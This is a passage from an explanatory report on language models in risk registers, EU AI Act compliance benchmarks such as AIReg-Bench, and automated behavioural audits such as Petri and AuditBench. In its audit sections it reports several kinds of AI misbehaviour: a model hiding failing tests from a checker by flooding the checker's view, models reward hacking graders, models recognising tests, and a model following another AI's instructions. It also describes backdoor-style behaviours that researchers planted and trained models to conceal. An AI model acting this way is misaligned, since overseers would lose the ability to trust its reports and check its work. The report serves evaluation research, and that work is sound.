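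Westergård's interviewees nevertheless said that AI can find risks an expert would not have thought of. This is plausible, since a language model was trained on text about far more industries than any one person has read about. A lender can use it to learn of something that went wrong at an insurer, but the model cannot take into account 40 complaints about the same problem to the lender's own call centre unless someone gives it those complaints.

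### Scores that are lower than people's

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 security and IT professionals and five language models to assess an imaginary company's business partner. The partner had answered 18 questions about its security, one for each of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures from the Center for Internet Security. Both groups rated the risk implied by each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). The models were Claude Opus 4.1, ChatGPT 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model did the task five times, and the researchers averaged its scores.

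| Partner's answer | People's average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| The inventory covers about 98% of hardware | 3.7 | 0.6 to 1.8 |
| The inventory covers about 85% of software | 5.5 | 3.2 to 5.8 |
| Scans for vulnerabilities take place monthly | 4.5 | 1.8 to 4.6 |
| All employees have yearly security training | 3.8 | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| All 18 answers | 3.60 | 1.50 to 2.92 |

The models' average score was 1.94, 1.66 points below the people's. But the two sets of scores tended to rise and fall together, with a Pearson correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. The models mostly put the answers in the right order of concern, so their ranking of the risks is more useful than their scores.

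Adding 1.66 to every model score would still leave the models' average 0.9 points below the people's average for the hardware inventory and 1.4 points above it for security training.

Pinto and colleagues found that the models gave lower risk scores than people did. They conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the partner being scored was imaginary, so there was no true level of risk to compare the scores with. The people also disagreed a lot with each other, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points. Of the 50 people, three were interns and only five worked mainly in security risk management.

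One possible reason for the gap is that the partner wrote its own answers, nearly all of them positive. Professionals who have seen such questionnaires before may not believe everything in them, while the models may have accepted the answers as true. The study did not test this explanation.

Scores also varied with experience, with senior staff and specialists giving an average of 3.87 and the others 3.12. The paper's text describes all the models as significantly below both groups, but according to its table, the difference between ChatGPT's 2.92 and the less senior group's 3.12 could easily be chance. ChatGPT was much closer to the people than the other four models were. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may score differently.

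Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated risk in dollars instead of points. They wanted to know how much more damage criminals could do with AI systems of increasing ability. One of their scenarios is ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment, aimed at small and medium-sized businesses. In simplified form, the expected damage per year is:

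number of attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these factors, discussed their differences, and then made new estimates. This takes weeks because each expert has to give about 50 estimates for the scenario, with reasons for each. The researchers therefore also simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional backgrounds and asking it for the same estimates.

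The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of the other factors, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied together. If the simulated experts put the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage at half the human figures, their total would be one-eighth of the human total, even with identical probabilities. In the full calculation, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts were therefore not good substitutes for people, even though their probabilities were close.

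The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues note that this could be real agreement, or that five invented backgrounds may not produce as many different views as nine people do. A reader who sees five similar estimates in a register could easily mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

Claude's estimates also sometimes fell as the test tasks got harder, when they should have risen or stayed the same. The researchers defined each level of AI ability by the hardest task the system could complete, and told Claude that the system could complete all the easier ones too, so a more capable system should be at least as useful to an attacker. The researchers may have ranked some tasks wrongly. The human experts also saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising numbers. Even so, one expert gave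 the same estimate for every task, and another gave an estimate that was a third of the starting value without AI.

Neither study can show whether the people or the models were closer to the truth, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Both studies are about cybersecurity, so the gap may differ for other risks. The one older result on another subject comes from a 2024 test by Collier and colleagues, which Westergård summarises. In that test, ChatGPT 3.5 produced useful ideas about the risks of product recalls, but its estimates of likelihood and severity were the least helpful part of its work.

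### False references

A language model can cite a real report for a claim the report does not make. The assistant at Inclus did this when it drafted a risk about losing customers. It cited a report by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, as evidence that strong customer relationships matter, but the report is about cross-border and emerging risks in Europe and does not discuss customer relationships. Westergård and the other participants noticed the error during their review. The assistant could search a library of documents as it wrote, so retrieval alone does not prevent this kind of mistake.

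In a much more public case, South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and announced on 26 April that it would withdraw the draft because it contained false references. The formal notice appeared in the government gazette in June. The minister responsible said the "most plausible explanation" was that somebody had included AI-generated references without checking them. Proving this would require earlier drafts, records of the AI tool's output or an account from whoever compiled the list.

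The number of false references in a document depends on what counts as false. The narrowest definition covers only works that do not exist. A broader one adds real works cited with the wrong author, title or journal, and a still broader one adds real works that do not support the claim they are cited for, such as the JRC report. Counts may also differ because one person checked the whole list and another checked a sample. Two different figures for the same document can therefore both be correct, and readers need the definition and the number of references checked to interpret either one.

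Invented references in a risk register can do more harm than invented scenarios. A reference is a claim about something that already exists, and readers use it to decide how seriously to take the rest of the row. One interviewee at Inclus argued that invented content rarely does much harm while an organisation is listing and assessing risks, because nobody knows in advance which risks will come true. This is a fair point about imagined scenarios, since a far-fetched one takes only a few minutes to discuss and may lead somebody to think of something more realistic.

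### How one low score keeps a risk from the board

The following row is an invented example of what a language model might write for the lender. The lender requires any risk with a score of 12 or more to go to the board.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The screening system rejects seasonal workers who would repay, because it treats the months between jobs as lost income |
| Likelihood | 2 out of 5 |
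| Impact | 4 out of 5 |
| Score | 8 |
| Control | A loan officer reviews every rejection |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |

The row is specific and complete, and the multiplication is right. The model chose a likelihood of 2 because the documentation shows few seasonal workers among past applicants and describes a human review of every rejection.

An expert in the lending department would choose 4. Since the documentation was written, the lender has opened branches in two seaside towns, where many applicants work only in summer. In busy weeks, the loan officers also confirm the system's rejections within seconds, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The expert agrees that the impact is 4, so the score is 4 × 4 = 16 and the risk should go to the board. With the model's score of 8, the risk stays in the department, although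 nobody with the authority to accept it has done so.

The gap in this example is two steps on a scale from 1 to 5, which is half the scale. The average gap in the study by Pinto and colleagues was smaller, at 1.66 points out of 10, or about a sixth of the scale. But a smaller gap can have the same effect when the correct score is close to the limit. If the right likelihood were 3, the score would be exactly 12, and a model's rating of 2 would still keep the risk from the board.

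The lender could lower the limit to 8 to allow for the model's low scores. The board would then see this row, but also many others. Of the 25 possible combinations of likelihood and impact, 13 score at least 8, compared with eight that score at least 12.

Someone who reads only the finished page would have no reason to question the 2. The next table sorts this section's errors by what it takes to find them.

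| Error | Visible on the page? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong multiplication or count | Yes | Do the sum again |
| Duplicate rows | Usually | Compare the descriptions |
| Generic risk | Yes | Try the sentence with another product's name |
| Risk that cannot apply to the system | Only if the page describes the system | Compare the risk with the system's inputs and outputs |
| Reference to a work that does not exist | No | Search for the work |
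| Real work that does not support the claim | No | Read the work |
| Likelihood too low | No | Ask the people who handle the cases, and look at recent figures |
| Control that does not work in practice | No | Watch the staff or examine the logs |
| Missing risk | No | Ask people how they really use the system |

A patient reader can find the errors in the first six rows. Finding those in the last three takes someone who knows the lender, and a more fluent draft does not make them easier to notice. Comparing the draft with legal requirements, the task that AIReg-Bench tests, might not reveal them either, because the row about seasonal workers has an entry in every column.

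The lender can make the low score easier to challenge by requiring the model to give a reason for it, as Westergård's assistant already must when it proposes to delete a risk. For this score, the model would write that few applicants are seasonal workers and that loan officers review every rejection. The head of consumer lending might not question a 2 with no explanation, but would probably know that the first reason is out of date and could check the second by looking at how long the reviews take.

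## Checking documents against legal requirements

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, so a lender that develops its own scoring system for the market must first assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that such an assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500. Companies and regulators would therefore like language models to do some of the work.

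AIReg-Bench tests how well language models assess whether an AI system complies with the EU AI Act. The model gets a short description of the system, the text of one article of the Act and an excerpt from the system's technical documentation. It then rates the probability that the system complies with that article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and explains its rating.

### How AIReg-Bench works

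Real technical documentation is rarely public, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. Fifteen excerpts cover each of eight uses: road traffic safety, gas supply, grading students, monitoring exams, hiring, dismissing employees, dispatching emergency services and credit scoring.

GPT-4.1 mini first invented a system and a company to develop it. It then read one article of the Act and proposed a subtle way for the system to breach that article. Finally, it wrote documentation that contained the breach without pointing it out. For a third of the excerpts, the researchers steered the model towards a compliant system instead.

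The excerpts cover five articles. The last column of the table lists faults that the legal experts often mentioned in their comments, as summarised by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested.

| Article | Subject | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | The developer leaves continued monitoring to the user |
| 10 | Data | Known gaps and biases remain in the data |
| 12 | Record keeping | The system does not log its intermediate steps |
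| 14 | Human oversight | There is no stop button or clear information about risks |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Nobody monitors the system continuously, or it has no fallback |

One excerpt describes a system that predicts traffic hazards and was trained mainly on data from wealthy central districts. The outlying areas had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average. The fictional developer tried to correct this but did not fully succeed, and added a warning to the manual.

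Six people with legal training rated the excerpts: two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student. Three of them read each excerpt, and the median of their scores became the reference label. The three who rated the traffic system gave it 2, 3 and 3 for compliance with Article 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave it 3, because the developer had documented the bias thoroughly but had not removed it.

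Much of the disagreement among the experts came from two people, one much stricter than the others and one much more lenient. Without them, Krippendorff's alpha would have been 0.786 instead of 0.651, but the researchers kept all the scores. The experts disagreed most about an excerpt on a credit-scoring system's risk management, which one expert scored 1 and the other two scored 5. The reference label is 5, so a model that answered 1 would have been four points off even though it agreed with one of the three experts.

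### How close the models came to the experts

Marino and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. In the table, a positive mean difference means the model was lenient. The last column gives the model's F1 score for identifying passes, counting scores of 4 and 5 as a pass and anything lower as a fail.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Mean difference | Mean absolute error | Above experts | Below experts | Pass/fail F1 |
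|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 0.458 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0.911 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 0.450 | 16.7% | 25.8% | 0.903 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 0.475 | 30.8% | 10.8% | 0.860 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 0.558 | 42.5% | 5.0% | 0.846 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 0.600 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0.845 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 | 0.592 | 42.5% | 4.2% | 0.830 |
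| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 | 0.625 | 22.5% | 35.8% | 0.913 |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 0.658 | 20.8% | 40.8% | 0.903 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 | 0.692 | 39.2% | 20.8% | 0.796 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 0.775 | 54.2% | 1.7% | 0.736 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest weighted kappa. It matched the experts' median exactly on 60% of the excerpts and was more than one point away on only seven of the 120. The paper's text also reports that it had the lowest mean absolute error, but the paper's table lists a slightly lower one for GPT-5, 0.450 against 0.458. That difference amounts to one point on one of the 120 excerpts, so the two models are practically tied on this measure.

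The researchers also tested whether a model could replace one of the three human experts. For each expert, they checked whether the model's scores on 60 excerpts were closer than that expert's to the scores of the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none. The test measures agreement between scorers, so passing it doesn't show that a model's scores are correct.

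The models need to be given the text of the law. When GPT-4o received only the article number, its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654. Extra training on legal material did not make up for the lack of a strong general model. Two models trained for legal work, Saul-7B and Saul-54B, scored 0.183 and 0.596, both below the weakest model in the table.

A brief search found no results for newer models on AIReg-Bench. Today's models may well agree more closely with the experts, but a kappa much above 0.863 would be hard to interpret because the experts agree only moderately with one another.

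### Why leniency matters more than average error

Suppose a system needs a score of 4 to pass, and experts would give ten systems a 3. A model that scores all ten one point too high has a mean absolute error of 1 and wrongly passes them all. A model that scores all ten one point too low has the same mean absolute error but fails them all, as the experts would.

Scoring errors far from the pass mark don't change the outcome. If a model gives a 1 to a system the experts scored 2, the system fails either way. This helps explain why o3, with a mean absolute error of 0.658, sorted passes from fails better than Grok 4, whose error was only 0.475. The five lenient models had F1 scores between 0.736 and 0.860, while the five strict ones scored between 0.845 and 0.913. The ranges overlap because strict models also make mistakes that lower F1, such as failing compliant systems.

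The most lenient model was o3 mini, which scored 54.2% of the excerpts above the experts' median and 1.7% below it. The paper does not report how many non-compliant systems o3 mini passed, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. About 43% of the experts' individual scores were 4 or 5, so perhaps 51 of the 120 excerpts should have passed. Since o3 mini scored only two excerpts too low, it must have passed nearly all of these. Its F1 of 0.736 then implies that it also passed about 35 of the 69 excerpts that should have failed, or roughly half.

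A wrong pass usually does more harm than a wrong fail, because people are less likely to catch it. When a model wrongly fails a system, the developer has good reason to complain, and a person will review the result. If the model wrongly passes the system, nobody in the company has much reason to object, and the people the system treats unfairly may never learn that it was assessed. But a strict model makes lawyers spend time on systems that already meet the requirements.

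Stricter instructions made GPT-4o less lenient on average, but its scores matched the experts' less closely. The standard instructions told the models to be "rigorous but fair". When the researchers told GPT-4o to be critical and "harsh but fair" instead, its mean difference from the experts fell from +0.458 to +0.125, but its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722 and its mean absolute error rose from 0.558 to 0.642. Its rank correlation with the experts also fell, from 0.842 to 0.791, so it was worse at telling good documents from bad ones. Subtracting half a point from each of its original scores would have removed most of the leniency without changing the order.

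Although o3 mini had the lowest kappa, its rank correlation of 0.798 was slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.779, which suggests that its main fault was scoring too high. Raising the pass mark may therefore work better than changing the instructions. A company could require a 5 from such a model instead of a 4. To choose the mark, it would need expert scores for a set of its own documents, and it would have to choose again whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

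### What the excerpts leave out

The experts found most of the excerpts realistic, with a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5. However, the researchers had told GPT-4.1 mini to place each breach in the system and describe it in the documentation, rather than create a breach by putting lies in the documentation or leaving details out. The traffic excerpt gives the exact figures that count against the developer, which few companies would disclose.

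The lender's documentation, for instance, mentions that a person reviews every rejection but not that these reviews are rushed in busy weeks. A model or a lawyer reading only the documentation could reasonably give the loan-screening system a 4 or 5 for human oversight. AIReg-Bench includes no logs, source code or interviews that would reveal such a problem.

Marino and colleagues interviewed six other compliance experts, who described real assessments as a long exchange between lawyers, technical staff and regulators. An assessor who reads that the lender "regularly" checks its data can ask when it last did so. The models in the test had one chance to answer and, unlike the human experts, could not look anything up.

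Each excerpt also covers only one article, so the test leaves out contradictions between different parts of a file. For example, the lender's risk register and accuracy tests could each look adequate on their own, even if the register lists the rejection of seasonal workers as a serious risk and the tests include no seasonal workers.

There is also little settled law to apply. When the researchers built the benchmark, courts had not interpreted the Act, and the technical standards meant to spell out its requirements were unfinished. Marino and colleagues describe their labels as a snapshot of September 2025. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns the Act's technical requirements into automatic tests, also acknowledges that people can reasonably disagree with its reading of the law until enforcement and standards settle it.

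### Tests on real documents

Researchers have tested models on real documents, but with easier questions. *Unmitigated?* (2026) examines how the world's largest companies respond to the risks of AI. A language model first decided whether each passage in a company's documents acknowledged an AI risk. It agreed with individual human coders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 to 0.88. The coders agreed with one another less, at 0.43 to 0.72. Deciding whether a passage mentions a risk takes much less judgement than deciding whether a company has done enough about it. Even so, a person reviewed the evidence before the researchers recorded that a company had acknowledged a risk.

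A larger project, reported in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), classified laws, standards and other governance documents by subject. The documents came from an archive kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The team, most of whom worked on the MIT AI Risk Initiative, first compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. According to CSET, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 based on that comparison and had it classify more than 950 documents.

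The model scored each document on how fully it covered a list of subjects, including 24 types of AI risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the results, describes a scale from 1 to 3 on which good coverage requires specific references and several sentences of description. The model did not have to judge whether anyone obeyed the rules or whether the rules would work.

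Six documents are enough to rule out a poor model but too few to show how often the chosen model will be wrong across all 950 documents. A sample that small may leave out some kinds of document in the archive, such as very long bills or technical standards. CSET's announcement names the chosen model but doesn't give its level of agreement with the reviewers. The project has since grown to more than 1,000 documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says that a systematic validation study is still in progress. For now, the initiative uses spot checks to find misclassifications and describes the patterns in its data as indicative.

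MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model tends to credit a document with covering a subject when the document contains governance-related language. In the pilot, "governance failure" was the most covered risk. This bias may have inflated that category in particular, because nearly every document in such an archive uses governance language.

### Compliance tools already on offer

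Many online tools claim to check compliance with the EU AI Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them. Eight are questionnaires, which apply fixed rules to the user's answers. Only two use AI, and one of those mostly follows a script. The study is therefore weak evidence about language models, but it shows what many developers now rely on. One questionnaire had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

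The researchers ran six imaginary systems through the eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 reports. Many reports used vague or conditional language. Their recommendations often repeated the legal duty without specifying who should do what. The tools covered the Act's risk categories better than its requirements on data, robustness and cybersecurity. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation and could give developers "a false sense of compliance".

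*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) uses 110 open-ended questions about the Act to compare three general-purpose assistants with five built to answer legal questions. The specialist assistants did not always give better answers. In a harder mode, a simulated user disputes the answer, which is useful because a developer who receives a bad verdict will probably argue with it. However, none of the questions requires the assistant to judge a company's documentation, which is part of the job along with knowing the law.

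### Documents written to please the checker

Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a good result from a language model, but they did not test this. They excluded lies and omissions from the excerpts and told GPT-4.1 mini not to claim in them that the systems complied with the law. Their results therefore describe how models judge candid documents that don't claim legal compliance.

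A developer could try to improve its score in several ways. The lender could leave out how many seasonal workers it rejects, borrow the Act's wording and write that "qualified staff exercise effective oversight of every decision", or declare seasonal workers outside the system's intended use. The fictional traffic company did something similar by declaring the suburbs out of scope. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged that this might not be enough, but the company's documentation had already disclosed the problem.

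The MIT project's model gave documents too much credit for governance-related language, which suggests that borrowed wording could raise compliance scores. That model was classifying subjects, though, and a model that judges compliance might be less affected by such language. A simple, direct test would be to add unsupported reassurances to the non-compliant excerpts in AIReg-Bench and see whether their scores rise.

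The same tricks can work on human assessors, but a developer can't send a lawyer 50 drafts in an afternoon. With a language model, the developer can keep rewriting a paragraph until it scores a 4. In an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, this kind of repeated refinement worked against code-review systems. Rewriting is harmless, and even useful, if the developer also fixes the system the document describes, but the score can also rise while that system stays the same.

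Documentation can also become misleading without any intent to deceive. *VERA* (2026), which describes a tool for assessing language models under the AI Act, points out that developers write the documentation after they run their tests. If they later repeat or update the tests, the filed document may no longer match the results, and a model that reads only the document cannot detect the mismatch.

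Testing the system itself avoids some of these problems. *Governance-as-Code* breaks the Act's technical requirements into 43 criteria that a program can check, each with a stated threshold. The lender could not pass such a test by rewriting a paragraph, but it could still tune its system to the published thresholds. Somebody also has to choose those thresholds, because the Act often gives no numbers. The paper evaluates only two systems and describes its eight measures of fairness as a deliberate simplification that will miss other biases.

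## How AI systems audit other AI systems

Chatbots and coding agents are hard to test against a fixed list of criteria, because people can ask them to do almost anything and some faults appear only in unusual situations. Developers therefore use one language model to create such situations for another, usually called the *target*. In an automated behavioural audit, an auditor model holds many conversations with the target, a judge model scores the transcripts, and people read some of them.

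Anthropic audits its new Claude models this way and publishes the results in their system cards. In October 2025 it also released Petri, an open-source tool that anyone can use to audit a model in a similar way.

### From a scenario to a score

Each session starts with a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation for the auditor to create. Suppose a lender uses a language model to answer customers' questions and wants to know whether the model would mislead a customer to protect the company. The seed instruction could describe a customer-service job at a lender whose records show that it rejected a loan by mistake, and ask the auditor to find out whether the model tells the customer.

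The auditor turns this into a conversation. In Petri, as Anthropic describes it, the auditor can write the target's standing instructions, send it messages, invent tools for it and make up their results. Here, the auditor would write the lender's instructions to its staff and then play the customer. When the target looks up the loan, the auditor would supply a fake record that shows the mistake. If the target admits the mistake at once, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try again with an added instruction to keep compensation costs down. The auditor can also *prefill* a reply, which means it writes the first words and the target continues from there.

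The judge then reads the transcript and scores it for deception and other bad behaviour. A person who reads the same transcript may disagree with the score. For example, the fake record may have been too unclear for the target to tell that the lender had made a mistake, in which case the fault lies with the auditor.

Petri's first tests covered 14 leading models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains the tool and lists more than 170 built-in seeds in *Inspect Petri*.

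Anthropic's internal audit is larger. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, lists about 1,300 scenarios, most of them written by hand. Some contain requests for help with fraud or weapons, some give the target an opportunity to misbehave unprompted, and others imitate routine use. Two auditor models, Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safeguards, each worked through the list, for a total of 2,600 sessions. Anthropic expected the Opus 4.7 version to be good at drawing out harmful behaviour.

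The judges used several dozen measures, including flattery, reckless use of tools and failure to admit shoddy work. The two auditors mostly agreed, and switching from one to the other never reversed a statistically significant difference between two targets. However, the auditors, the judges and the target were all Claude models, so they may have shared some blind spots.

People cannot read everything such an audit produces. Anthropic reports that its whole alignment assessment of Opus 4.8, which examined whether the model behaves as its developers intend, involved more than a hundred hours of expert time and a manual inspection of "hundreds or thousands" of transcripts. A hundred hours spread over the 2,600 audit sessions alone would allow just over two minutes for each, and one session can contain dozens of conversations. The judge's scores therefore matter a lot. If people read mainly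 the transcripts with the worst scores, they will catch many of the judge's false alarms but few of the faults it overlooked.

### Faults that are too rare for the audit

Anthropic reports each measure as an average over all sessions, which can hide a rare but serious fault. If a target scores 1 out of 10 for deception in 2,597 sessions and 10 in the other three, its average is 1.01. A reader who sees only that average would not know that the target had deceived anyone.

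The fault may also never come up. A fault that appears in one session out of 10,000 has only a 23% chance of appearing in 2,600 sessions. A scenario designed to provoke it would improve the odds, but somebody has to think of it first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the company has since broadened its testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

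The same announcement reports that Opus 5.5 has the best audit scores of any model so far. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in a separate test of computer tasks without the usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can therefore have a good average on a broad audit and still be weak in one area, so a company that plans to use the model in that area needs the narrower test.

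A model can also look for faults in records of the target's past behaviour, without setting up a test scenario. During the training of Opus 4.8, Anthropic had Opus 4.7 summarise several hundred thousand transcripts and rate each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers then read some of the summaries and transcripts. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. A person reading 1,000 transcripts at random would expect to find one such case. The automated search found enough cases to show several variants, such as submitting an answer that the model's own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

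Anthropic also monitors most of its staff's use of new models. In one incident, a language model was acting as a checker while Opus 4.8 worked on a programming task. The checker read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript to prevent Opus 4.8 from finishing too early, and told it to continue while tests were still failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the message and concluded that some of the failing tests were not a fair measure of its solution. It then decided to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the part of the transcript that the checker could see.

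Anthropic calls such attempts very rare. This one resembles rewriting a compliance document until it scores a 4, except that the audited party was a model and nobody had told it to deceive the checker. If an auditor reads only the end of a transcript, the model it audits can easily hide a failure. The auditor would have avoided this problem by reading the whole transcript or running the tests itself.

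### Targets that recognise a test

An audit's scores will be too favourable if the target behaves better when a situation looks like a test. To study this, Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 how likely each of a set of transcripts was to be artificial. The model easily told fully simulated sessions from 89 real ones. This worries Anthropic because it has put more work into making the simulated sessions realistic than most alignment tests receive. Anthropic suspects that text written by a language model contains small clues in style and plot that are hard to remove.

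The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, similarly found that Opus 4.8 could tell real records from artificial versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. In one of AISI's sabotage tests, Opus 4.8 also raised the possibility that it was being tested, without being asked, 26.3% of the time.

One way to make a test harder for the target to recognize is to include more real material. In some of Anthropic's sessions, the target works on an isolated computer with working tools and sometimes copies of the company's code. Many of these sessions continue real work by an Anthropic employee, and Opus 4.8 had more trouble identifying them as tests. But they consist almost entirely of the original session, with a few artificial turns at the end, so the model may have been responding mainly to the genuine part. This method also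 can't produce a situation that has never happened, such as a target's first chance to copy itself to an outside server.

A target that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. When Anthropic altered the model's internal calculations to suppress signs of this recognition, the model's behaviour changed only modestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports that the newer model voiced suspicions of a test less often than its recent predecessors, for reasons the company does not know. Opus 5 may recognise fewer tests, or it may only mention them less. The second possibility is serious because Anthropic also found signs inside the model that it sometimes took a grader into account without writing about it.

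Petri's scenarios are probably easier to recognise as tests than Anthropic's internal ones, since the auditor has to invent every user and tool result, but Petri has the advantage of being able to compare models from different companies. For the Opus 4.8 card, Meridian Labs and AISI ran a newer version, Petri 3.0, with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as auditors. They averaged the scores of three judges from three companies, which limits the effect of any judge's preference for models from its own company. Opus 4.8 did better than the other publicly available models on nearly all six measures. The two organisations also skimmed the transcripts, focusing on attempts to undermine safety measures, and found one clear case of seriously worrying behaviour, in which Opus 4.8 followed another AI system's instructions.

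### Planting a flaw to see whether the auditor finds it

As with software, measuring recall requires a target with known flaws. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. In a 2025 test by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective. People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same model to AI agents instead, so that researchers could repeat the test. Anthropic said in October 2025 that its auditing agents could "reliably flag misaligned behaviors".

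Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a more varied set of targets in *AuditBench*, with less reassuring results. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Some are easy to see, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in certain conversations. One target favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another only praises people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

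The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some targets on 3,000 example conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about invented tests in which the model had behaved that way. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked directly, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers also trained them to hide it. The milder method gave the target good examples of replies that revealed nothing, and the stronger method also penalised replies that admitted the behaviour. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and two hiding methods gave 56 targets.

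The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) while investigating, and then had to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged any of the ten correct. The auditor examined every target 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. The table shows some of the results.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the flaw |
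|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many pieces of text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an early version of Petri | 30.9% |
| A change to the target's internal calculations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

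With the second helper, the target writes the user's messages. The target that flatters Anthropic's researchers often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to ask the same questions while posing as employees of different companies, and the answers exposed the favouritism. The auditor rarely found the flaw by chatting alone, but with this helper it found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another.

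These success rates measure recall with ten guesses, not precision. Each target has only one planted behaviour, so up to nine guesses in a successful run may be wrong, though some of those may describe oddities Llama had before the researchers trained it.

Running the audit several times raises recall, but by less than the average suggests, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. If every flaw had a 35.5% chance of being found in each run, five runs would find it 89% of the time. The auditor, using chat alone, found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. On one target that argued against laws to regulate AI, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, and at that rate five runs would find the flaw only about 28% of the time. Five runs would also produce 50 guesses, and in a real audit nobody would know in advance which one was right.

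Combining different methods may help more than repeating one. With the Petri transcripts, the auditor found the target's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 through chat alone. But it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 through chat alone. The transcripts seem to have distracted it from questions it would otherwise have asked. Auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and half of these auditors used their questions to follow up suggestions from Petri, such as a desire for self-preservation. Petri's scenarios at the time mostly involved dramatic sabotage, and none of the 14 behaviours closely resembled that.

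### Why a finding can pass unnoticed

The auditor often had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery. Another target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. A tool that reads the target's internal calculations pointed to programming contests and their input formats, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles.

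The auditor also failed to use some helpful tools. In two-thirds of the runs in which it could have the target continue a piece of plain text, it never did so. The helper models raised the success rate largely because they tried many different inputs without the auditor having to come up with them. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool that produces good evidence by itself may do little for an agent, so developers need to test the two together.

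The honesty tool harmed the audits because it often led targets to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor spent its time on these false leads. A confession is therefore poor evidence unless the auditor can also get the target to show the behaviour.

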